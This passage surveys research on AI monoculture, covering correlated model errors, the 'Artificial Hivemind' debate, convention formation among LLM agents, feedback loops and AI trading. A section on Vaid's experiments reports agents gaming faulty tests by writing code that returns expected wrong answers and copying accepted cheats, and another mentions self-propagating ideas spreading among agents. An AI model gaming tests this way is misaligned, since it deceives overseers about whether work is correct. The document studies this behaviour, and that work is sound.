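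The right baseline depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants to know how many banks might fail together has no reason to adjust for how hard the questions are. If every bank's model gets a hard question wrong, the banks lose money together just as they would if the models shared a flaw. But a regulator who wants banks to buy different models should care about the cause, since a different model may do no better on a question that is hard for all of them. And if the banks' human analysts would also have got the question wrong, the shared failure is not new.

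Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the instructions, to study people's chances of being rejected by every model. The models were similar, but it was rare for all of them to exclude the same person. Even a single model gave somewhat different predictions when the instructions changed, so two banks that use the same model could reach different decisions just because their staff wrote different instructions.

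This is less alarming than the 20% exclusion rate in the hiring simulation, but each simulated firm rejected three-quarters of applicants, which makes rejection by every firm much more likely.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Models can also resemble each other when there is no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and studied models' responses. In the best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

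They also found that different companies' models often gave nearly the same answer. For each request, they took the 50 answers out of 1,250 that most resembled one another. Those 50 came from about eight models on average, whereas all of them might have come from one model if each model had its own style.

Yulia Tsvetkov, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2026) that the findings raised concerns about groupthink, shared blind spots and correlated errors. But models that use the same river metaphor aren't making an error, so evidence that they write alike gives some reason to look for shared mistakes without showing that the models make them.

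*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated parts of the study with 15 newer models. The answers were again concentrated, with 80.5% of the metaphors for time using a river. But the rest formed many smaller groups instead of a second main cluster. In one set of the original team's data, 90.2% of answers used rivers and only 3.3% used weaving. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so they overstate how alike answers are on other topics.

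Their more important criticism is that the baseline was too low. Jiang and colleagues used software that turns each answer into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. A score above 0.8 seemed high because answers to unrelated requests typically scored about 0.11. But any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary, so Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

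Some of the original finding still holds under this test. About 61% of the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models could be accurately reproducing a human habit. Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026. They now describe the weaver cluster as secondary and acknowledge that answers to unrelated requests are not a matched baseline.

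The two teams also disagree about remedies. Jiang and colleagues tried a method of choosing a model's words that was supposed to increase variety, found that it barely helped, and concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that there was no good evidence that this method increases variety. They instead reworded the request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery.

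All five of their rewordings increased the measured variety. With the strongest ones, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and more answers could not be classified. An AI company could add such instructions without any effort from users, but more surprising metaphors would not necessarily mean more independent judgements about a loan or a war.

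### Why models might resemble one another

The most obvious explanation for models' similar errors is that they learn from the same text. Most companies train on large parts of the public internet, which repeats the same stories and mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues' experiments with older systems support this: sharing training data reliably made the systems fail the same people more often. Training models on the outputs of the same larger model, known as distillation, can have a similar effect.

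Companies also tune their models in similar ways. A common method trains a "reward model" to predict which answers people will like, then adjusts the LLM to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and found that reward models matched people's judgements less well when people considered the answers similar in quality. If a reward model gives one of two equally good answers a higher score, training will push the LLM towards that answer. If several companies' reward models give the same answer the higher score, their LLMs will converge on it even though people consider both answers equally good.

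*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) provides some evidence that such tuning narrows what a model produces. For example, the book reviews that models wrote for the study were overwhelmingly positive. Low variety within a model is different from similarity between models, but a general push towards friendly answers could produce both.

Nearly all leading LLMs use a design called the transformer. Goel and colleagues also examined models built on an alternative called Mamba, and their preliminary analysis suggested that switching to it might not make errors diverse.

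A more ambitious explanation is that models become alike because they are all learning about the same world. A model represents each word or image internally as a list of numbers, and the lists for related things tend to be close together. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical picture of reality, even if the models differ in design or training data. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), early tests supported this because more capable models had more similar representations.

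*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that those tests can give larger models higher similarity scores by chance, because larger models use longer lists of numbers. Models with more layers also have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the score of the best match. After the paper estimated and corrected for these chance effects, little evidence remained that the models' overall arrangements were converging, but models still tended to agree about which things were close neighbours.

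Two hand-drawn maps of a town agree in this way if both put the bakery next to the bank and the school next to the park, but place the two pairs different distances apart. The researchers call their weaker version of the hypothesis "Aristotelian". They don't know why models converge on neighbours but not on the larger arrangement.

Even the stronger version would not by itself explain why models make the same mistakes. Models that converged on an accurate picture of reality would agree more because they were right more often. For them to agree when they are wrong, something must mislead them all in the same way, such as errors repeated across the internet or a tuning practice that developers share.

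### From the models' errors to people's

When Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect metaphors from people for comparison, they suspected that LLMs had written most of the answers and left those answers out of the study. If they were right, many participants had submitted a model's words as their own. But copying a metaphor for a small payment is very different from letting a model decide whether to lend money.

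Studies show that LLMs can make people's writing more alike. Padmakumar and He, cited by Schaeffer and colleagues, found that writing with a model tuned to follow instructions made the content of texts less varied. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that LLMs narrow people's perspectives and reasoning as well as their language.

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, argues that AI has made the wording of computer code more alike without necessarily making programmers' approaches to a problem more alike. He studied code that people submitted to contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Programmers often need a "seed", an arbitrary number that starts a random process, and they increasingly chose 42. The number was already a joke among programmers, taken from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's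 Guide to the Galaxy*, and LLMs appear to have reinforced its use. A shared seed has little effect on anyone's decisions, so its spread is little evidence that AI can steer them.

Forecasts are a better test because they are judgements that later events can prove wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro used questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. He ran three studies to test whether LLMs made the same errors as one another, whether human forecasts moved towards the LLMs' forecasts, and whether people's biases came to resemble the models'.

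#### The models' forecasts

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. He defined each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and it stayed about the same when he removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

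Three models with this correlation are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2 independent models, though the paper gives 1.3. All three also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

The correlation partly reflects the way Spiro measured errors, though. Suppose two people forecast a series of coin flips, and their estimates of the chance of heads vary independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Both estimates will be far too low whenever the coin lands heads and far too high whenever it lands tails. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96, although neither person has made a serious mistake. Spiro notes that correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research. It would be fairest to compare individual people and models on the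 same 568 questions.

#### The pull on human forecasters

To see whether the models influenced people, Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. For each, he compared the Metaculus community's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023. The community's forecasts had moved towards the LLMs', with a correlation of 0.20.

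But people and models could both have been moving towards the truth. Spiro therefore estimated the pull of the eventual outcome and the pull of the LLMs' forecasts together. The pull of the outcome was clear. The LLMs had a coefficient of only 0.023, so if the community's forecast was 40% and the models' was 70%, the models would pull the community up by 0.023 × 30, or about 0.7 percentage points. The p-value was 0.36, so an effect at least this large would appear 36% of the time even if the models had no influence.

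The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.027 to 0.073, so the true pull could be zero or as much as 2.2 points in the same example. A pull of 0.073 would carry over only about 0.5% (0.073²) of the models' risk floor, but 7.3% of any bias they all shared.

The study could easily have missed a small effect. If the true coefficient were 0.023, the study would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough for an 80% chance, but the study's margin of error implies that it would take about 1,300.

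A greater limitation is that the second forecast came only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people had much experience with it. GPT-4o did not exist yet, so Spiro tested whether people had moved towards what later models would say. The result is weak evidence of how forecasters use AI in 2026.

Metaculus users were also less likely than most people to defer to the models. The community's Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error that averages the squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.084. The best of the three models scored 0.161, so copying the models would have made the community's forecasts worse. The community forecast is also a median, so a few users copying the models would barely change it. A less skilled person with a better model would have more reason to follow it.

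#### Biases that people already had

In the last study, Spiro compared which subjects people and models were too confident about. Before ChatGPT, the patterns were similar, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. On technology questions, for example, people overestimated the chance of events by 25.0 percentage points and the models by 24.9. After ChatGPT, the correlation fell to −0.28, whereas one would expect it to rise if people were absorbing the models' biases.

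Spiro concludes that the models probably learned their biases from people, but the data are too sparse to be sure. Only 60 questions, eight of them about technology, came from the later period, and a test showed that the fall in correlation could easily be due to chance. The earlier similarity might also be partly accidental, because Spiro judged people and models against the same events. If several promising technologies happened to fail, both would look too optimistic.

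If people and models do share biases, then giving human staff half the weight protects an institution less than the earlier formula suggested. That formula assumed that the staff's errors were unrelated to the models' and to those of staff elsewhere. Without this assumption, the risk floor for many institutions becomes:

floor = w²rs + 2w(1−w)c + (1−w)²h

Here w is the weight on the model, c is the covariance between a model's errors and those of staff at another institution, and h is the covariance between the errors of staff at different institutions. Suppose s is 1, r is 0.77, h is 0.2, c is 0.3 and w is 0.5. The floor is then about 0.39, twice what the earlier formula gives and almost twice the 0.2 that would remain if the institutions used no AI. The value of c is only illustrative, but the example shows why an organisation can't assume its staff will cancel out a model's mistakes.

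#### Testing deference directly

Spiro calls for an experiment that randomly gives some forecasters AI help and others none. He cites Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), who found that LLM assistants improved people's forecasts. That finding doesn't measure how readily people would adopt an assistant's errors, because someone might use a forgotten fact the assistant supplied and still reject its bad conclusion.

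An experiment could separate these effects by recording people's estimates before and after they see a model's answer. Someone who moves from 40% to 55% after seeing a forecast of 70% has moved halfway to the forecast, giving it a weight of 0.5. Experimenters could randomly make some forecasts too high and compare the weight people give to good and bad advice. Loan officers who followed the good advice and ignored the bad would gain from the model without passing on its errors. If they gave both the same weight, they would pass on part of any bias in the model, and every bank whose staff used the model this way would lean in the same direction.

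## Whether interacting AI systems form and reinforce a consensus

If an analyst adopts part of a model's bias, the damage may stop there, or it may grow if other models read the analyst's report or learn from it. A consensus that steers institutions would have to reinforce itself in some such way. AI agents can influence one another directly while they work, and models can learn from text written by other models or their users.

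### How agents settle on a convention

The naming game shows how agreement can arise from interaction alone. Agents meet in random pairs, and each picks a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its recent meetings and can use them to guess what its next partner will pick. Groups of people who play the game can end up all using the same name, even though nothing rewards agreement across the group.

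*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested groups of 24 copies of one model in a naming game, where two agents meet and each tries to pick the same name as the other. The agents chose from ten letters of the alphabet, and each gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent saw a record of its last five meetings, and its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group. With each of the four models tested, the groups agreed on a single letter, and with all but the oldest model they did so by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, at a similar speed.

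Some letters won much more often than others, even though all of them worked equally well. Sometimes individual agents already preferred the winning letter. For example, when the list was the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly started with A, and the groups settled on A.

In other cases the preference appeared only after agents had interacted. Copies of Llama 3.1 choosing between Q and M picked M 50.8% of the time in their first meeting, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, so a test of a single new agent would have found no bias. By the third meeting they picked M 56.3% of the time. This happened because the agents responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, picked M next 84.8% of the time, while an agent with the letters reversed picked Q only 45.1% of the time. M therefore turned up in more successful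 matches, which led more agents to pick it again.

Once a group had agreed on one letter, Ashery and colleagues tried to overturn the convention by adding committed agents that always played the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2%, or about one agent in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In similar experiments with people, the figure was about 25%. Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreed on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any committed agents.

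This last result resembles steering, because the group began in full agreement on one option and still moved to the one the model favoured, but the choice was only between two letters.

### What a group returns to

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeated the game with pairs of words and four models. Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there was none. Larger groups were more predictable. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o groups that settled on the favoured word rose from 63% to 100% as the groups grew. The size at which the outcome became certain varied from two agents to about 10,000. For the larger sizes, the researchers recorded how each model responded to every possible history, then simulated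 agents that followed those records.

Different models often favoured different words. Groups of Qwen and Phi agents choosing between "her" and "his" settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences. Every group in both studies contained only one model, so neither study shows what happens when a group mixes models with opposite leanings.

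De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, moved from names to opinions. They showed each agent a list of the opinions that all the other agents held and asked which of two opinions it supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, nearly all the answers fitted one formula:

chance of choosing opinion A = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

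Here m is the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own leaning towards A. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, so a larger majority for A makes an agent more likely to choose A.

Suppose β is 2 and 95% of the agents support B, although the model leans towards A. If the leaning h is 0.1, an agent that sees this majority chooses B about 96% of the time, so the majority persists. If h is 0.4, an agent chooses B only 88% of the time. As agents update, support for B falls to about 88%, then 81%, 71%, 51% and 18%, and the group ends up almost unanimous for A. When β is 2, conformity can hold a group to an opinion its members would otherwise reject only if h is below about 0.27.

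More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell below the line for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, and about 30% did for GPT-5 Mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the difference by adding stubborn agents and later removing them. On a question about gender, 35 stubborn agents converted a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after they were removed. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, the group returned to renewables even after 225 stubborn agents had been added and removed.

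Only the energy group returned to the model's own leaning after a large disturbance, as an emergent consensus would have to do to steer markets, militaries or news systems. The gender group's opinion was just as stable, but the people who added the stubborn agents had chosen it. People can therefore choose a lasting consensus for agents, and may have stopped interfering long before anyone examines it.

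The experiment probably exaggerates conformity. The agents saw only a list of others' opinions, without facts or arguments, and had to reply with only an opinion. An intelligence analyst's agent, by contrast, would normally have satellite images or intercepted messages to weigh against the majority view. The Gemini and GPT models also did little or no reasoning before answering.

### When it pays to match or to differ

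Agents may also agree because they can predict one another. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* tested this without letting agents communicate. It separates similarity by default from similarity that responds to incentives. The researchers asked 16 LLMs and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. One version of the task only required a valid answer. The others offered a reward for matching a partner's answer or for giving a different one. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

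| Reward | Two people | Two copies of one LLM | Two different LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| For matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| For differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models responded to the incentives. The number 1 made up 5.8% of their answers when matching brought no reward and 78.8% when it did. But they were much worse than people at giving different answers when differing was rewarded. In that case, Gemma 3 27B still gave the same answer as its copy 93% of the time.

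The models' written reasoning usually described a sensible strategy, such as choosing something obscure. The models could also produce many possible answers. When told to list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random, copies of the same model agreed only 12% of the time. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy reduced agreement far less, by about two percentage points.

Firms often need to make different choices, for example so that they don't all buy the same asset. These results suggest that two firms using copies of one model could make the same choice even if both had told it to choose differently from others. Using models from different companies would help, since this cut agreement from 27% to 8%, but those models might still make the same factual errors. The agents in this experiment also chose only once, so it could not test whether their agreement would grow over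 repeated choices.

### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents pick up behaviour that their instructions forbid. Its 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agent could submit correct code and fail the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

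In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

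That comparison could partly reflect differences between problems or rounds. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid changed only what agents saw in a shared record of their teammates' work. In one, adding one cheat labelled as accepted raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for the main model, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. The main model often cheated even with no cheat in view, and another experiment suggests why. When Vaid told lone agents that code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that weren't told this.

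Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the record cheated. A record contains the method as well as the verdict, so an agent can copy a cheat even if the reviewer rejected it. A line stating that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%.

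When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated. In smaller experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation, but the effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

In all 84 trials where Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. A network that mixed it with other models might therefore spread cheating less easily. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the task, because another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model did.

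Beliefs and goals can spread in a similar way. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes ideas that agents pass on by persuading one another in ordinary messages. Agents also saved the ideas in files, which preserved them when an agent's working memory was cleared. The ideas did not spread to agents that had received an explicit warning about self-propagating ideas.

### From games to institutions

In the naming game no answer is wrong, so nothing outside the group can correct its choice. Institutions face some choices like this. If a navy says it will "suspend passage" through a strait, editors, traders and analysts have to decide whether to call that a closure, an exercise or a blockade. Agents that exchange messages could settle on one of these words by convention, and the word could then influence what people do. But whether ships are sailing through is a matter of fact that a convention can't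 directly change.

The size of the minority needed to overturn a convention in the games won't apply elsewhere either. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated simple agents that follow the majority of their neighbours, past and present. Longer memories favoured the existing convention, while letting committed agents move around the network sharply lowered the number needed to overturn it. In many of their set-ups, the minority always won given enough time. A figure such as 2% or 67% therefore describes a particular group of agents with a particular pattern of contact. Shymanski and colleagues also warn that LLM simulations of society are still unreliable.

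Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents post, offers a more natural test. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examined it when it had over two million registered agents. The average content of posts stabilized quickly, but individual posts remained varied and did not become more alike. Agents barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they talked to. No lasting leaders emerged, and the agents didn't agree on which members were influential.

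*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month, found more social influence. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, converged on the norms of particular communities, and objected when others broke them.

Both findings could be right. Agents might learn how a community expects them to post without adopting the same beliefs about the world, which would produce many local conventions but no general consensus. Moltbook's agents also had little at stake and no common task, whereas agents at a bank might have to approve one another's work. Vaid's experiments suggest that approval matters a great deal.

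### When people and models learn from each other

AI systems can also reinforce a consensus more slowly, through the people who use them. Companies train models on what people write and which answers they prefer. People adopt some of what the models tell them, which then shapes the data companies use to train new models. Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that this loop could entrench a population's existing beliefs, including false ones, until evidence can hardly change them.

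Their mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. At each step, every person makes a new measurement with some random error. People combine their own measurements with the AI's current estimate, and the AI combines all of their estimates into a new one. Everyone treats what they receive as independent evidence. But the AI's estimate already includes each person's earlier views, so people count the same evidence repeatedly.

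Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's confidence and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as equally trustworthy, and 0 means ignoring it. A piece of evidence goes from the AI to N − 1 people and back, so each round trip multiplies its influence by:

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If the product is below 1, the influence fades with each trip. If it is above 1, early errors grow exponentially, too fast for new measurements to correct. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth if the product is 1 or less, and that everyone becomes certain of a false value if it is above 1.

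With 100 people, weights of just over 0.1 are enough to cross this threshold. Qiu and colleagues point out that trust tends to fall as groups grow, so a chatbot with a billion users may not be far above it. If the AI gives all its users together only as much weight as one person, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Even then, lock-in might not happen if people or developers realised that the evidence was circular and discounted it.

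Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 LLM agents that repeatedly consulted an "authority", another LLM that summarised the agents' own views. On all four topics they tried, the agents' initially varied opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the agents had instructions about how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence.

The evidence about real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. The analysis measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in people's own messages. Variety fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as one would expect if training on recent human data strengthened the loop.

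This is weak evidence of lock-in. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for other differences, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after version changes, but only two were statistically significant. A new version may also change what people use a chatbot for. Qiu and colleagues call the results early evidence and say they aren't sure what caused the drops.

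Messages to a chatbot are also weak evidence of how people speak or write to one another. The earlier experiments on writing found that working with an LLM can make people's texts more alike, but a feedback loop requires this change to persist and enter the next model's training data. Qiu and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which interaction with AI amplified people's biases, but caution that the tasks, such as sorting images into two categories, don't represent ordinary use.

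### Models that learn from models' text

Text can also pass from one model to the next through training rather than persuasion. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models "collapse" when developers repeatedly train them on text that earlier models generated. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes collapse as performance worsening with each cycle until the model is useless.

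Rare cases are especially likely to be lost, as *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes for models that generate images and similar data. Suppose one document in 100 mentions that a naval exercise ended peacefully without ships being turned back. A model that learned this frequency exactly and wrote 100 new documents would have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of omitting the point from all of them. If that happened, a successor trained only on those documents would never learn that such an outcome was possible, and neither would later models trained only on the successor's output.

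Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers can avoid collapse by adding generated text to the original data instead of replacing that data. A simple case shows why. Suppose a model learns only one number, such as the average length of a naval exercise, and estimating it from a batch of texts adds a random error with a variance of 1. The first model learns from real texts, and each later model learns from texts generated by the one before it.

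If every new batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after 100 generations the variance is 100. If the developer keeps every batch, the hundredth is a hundredth of the data, so it moves the estimate by only a hundredth of its own error. The total variance is then 1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + …, which never exceeds about 1.64.

Keeping the old data stops the error from growing much, but it doesn't remove the first model's mistake. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that accumulating data cannot improve performance from one generation to the next. Improvement requires new information. If 10% of each batch in the example were fresh, real text and the rest came from the previous model, only a tenth of the first model's error would remain after 22 generations. New random errors would still enter, but their variance would level off at about 5.3 instead of growing without limit. With only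 1% real text, it would level off at about 50.

Later work broadly agrees. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that models inevitably collapse when they train only on generated data, and that a high enough share of real data keeps them stable. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that models collapse when generated data fully replaces real data, and argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome.

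*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Here "collapse" means that a model stops improving, or does worse than it would have with purely real data. That can happen without the model drifting further from reality over successive generations, and only such drift would create a false belief that reinforces itself.

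The reply is also less reassuring about current events than about general knowledge. A model can learn how naval exercises usually end from an archive of text written before chatbots, but that archive contains nothing about an announcement made this morning. For recent news, models depend on new reports, which other models may have helped to write.

Model collapse does not necessarily create a consensus. If each company trained only on its own models' output, random errors would push the models in different directions and make them less alike. The models would become more alike if all the companies trained on the same web pages. The risk of a consensus therefore depends more on the companies' reliance on a common pool of text than on how much of that text is artificial.

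### Loops that correct errors and loops that amplify them

Most real loops contain both old outputs and new facts. Suppose a series of briefings estimates the chance that a navy is blockading a strait. Each briefing gives weight a to the previous one and the rest to fresh evidence, and the models that write the briefings share a tendency to add b percentage points. If the evidence supports an estimate of F, then:

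next estimate = a × previous estimate + (1 − a) × F + b

If b is zero and a is below 1, the loop corrects errors, but sometimes slowly. If a is 0.9 and a false alarm raises the estimate by 40 points, about 24 of those points remain after five briefings, so the correction may come too late to prevent a crisis.

If the models share a leaning b, the estimate settles at F + b/(1 − a), so the loop magnifies the leaning even while it corrects random errors. For example, if the evidence supports a 10% chance of a blockade and the models add five points each time, the briefings settle at 20% when a is 0.5 and at 60% when a is 0.9. They return to that level after a disturbance, like the market whose agents held a price above its true value, so this would count as steering.

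The result depends on models being biased in the same direction. If half of them added five points and the other half subtracted five, the biases would roughly cancel, so it matters that Flint and colleagues found models settling on opposite words. The result also depends on how much new evidence gets through. Writers who can tell that two reports share an origin can count them once, which lowers *a*. Shared origins can be hard to detect in prices and AI-written news, because both may reflect a model's earlier judgement without showing its source.

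The timing of warnings also mattered in Vaid's experiments. A warning from an honest agent cut cheating to 20% if the record had not yet labelled the cheat as accepted, but 82% of agents cheated despite the same warning if it had. In groups that had seen an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes tests the agents can't see, so that objections can be raised before the work is approved.

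## Evidence from financial markets

Markets are easier to test than armies or newsrooms, because researchers can compare every price in a simulation with what the asset is worth. Several teams have filled simulated markets with AI traders to see which way they push prices. How much these results matter depends partly on how much real trading AI does.

### How much of the market AI moves

Financial firms use AI widely but rarely let it trade. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of those that completed the full survey used AI agents to support decisions that people controlled. Agents could act within set limits at 46% of firms, but only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy.

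Fewer than one in ten firms surveyed expected agents to execute trades within a year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide on trades on its own. Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, and they described their own practices. Human traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) also expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because an agent might go rogue.

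The evidence from the European Union is similar. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), from the EU's securities regulator, counted 836 uses of AI that firms reported in late 2025, about half of them still in development. Ten were for algorithmic trading, three for high-frequency trading and 20 for managing portfolio risk. Most of the rest were for office tasks such as summarising documents and writing code.

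Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* points out that the survey was voluntary and not necessarily representative. About 44% of the respondents were in Portugal or Malta, and a third had ten employees or fewer, so the survey could easily have missed the firms that trade most. In France, the AMF's *The use of AI by financial market participants in France* (2026) found that 90% of 69 financial firms used AI or planned to within a year. But of the 106 uses the firms described in detail, only 1% applied directly to investment services.

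These surveys count firms and uses rather than money, so they can't show what share of trading AI controls. They also miss AI's influence through advice. A chatbot that persuades a million savers to sell can move prices without placing any trades itself. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% had used AI tools for investment decisions.

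Some designs would give AI agents much more of the work. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes 44 agents that divide an institution's money among 18 kinds of asset. People write the investment policy, and the agents make forecasts, build 21 competing portfolios and vote on them. One agent is assigned to disagree by finding the portfolio that differs most from the others' average while still offering at least 75% of the best available return for its risk. Its dissent could expose a blind spot within one institution, but two institutions that ran the same system might get similar dissent as well as similar advice. All three researchers are founders of the company Altbridge. The paper illustrates the system with a single run, which can't show how well it would perform.

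### Crashes without a shared aim

Trading programs moved together long before LLMs. Ross and colleagues recall the Flash Crash of May 2010, when algorithms with similar rules reacted to the same falling prices and briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion of market value. Kohli gives two earlier examples. In October 1987, investors managed $60–90 billion of shares with formulas that sold when prices fell. In August 2007, funds that had used similar statistical methods to buy similar shares all sold them at once.

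None of these programs was trying to cause a crash. In 2010 prices soon recovered, and nothing pulled them back down to their lowest point, whereas a consensus that steered the market would have.

### Whether better models trade more alike

Ross and colleagues tested whether LLMs share tendencies that could move a market. They split each order into the part that corrects mispricing and the remainder. For example, if a model usually buys 1.5 shares for every dollar of underpricing but buys 36 when a share is underpriced by $20, then 30 of those shares correct the mispricing and the remainder is six.

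The researchers put 64 trading scenarios to seven LLMs and averaged five answers from each model to each scenario. The scenarios varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, price volatility and analysts' views. For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line relating its orders to the gap. They then checked whether different models' orders tended to fall above or below their lines in the same scenarios.

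The remainders were more alike in pairs of more capable models, whether the researchers measured capability with a test of knowledge and reasoning or with people's ratings of chatbots' answers. Capability and whether the two models came from the same company together explained 58% of the variation between pairs using the test and 48% using the ratings.

A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021. The risk floor, which adding models could not remove, was 0.010. Dividing the floor by the variance gives an average correlation of about 0.48, so even a thousand such models would reduce risk only about as much as two independent ones.

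The evidence that correlation rises with capability is weaker than it appears. Seven models make 21 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each model belongs to six of them. The paper lists knowledge scores for eight models, seven of which must have formed the panel. Two scored about 35%, and the other six scored between 72% and 88%. At least six of the 21 pairs therefore included a weak model, or 11 if both weak models were on the panel. If the weak models traded erratically, their remainders would not match any other model's, and this alone could produce much of the trend. The strongest model in the list, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is now well behind the best available.

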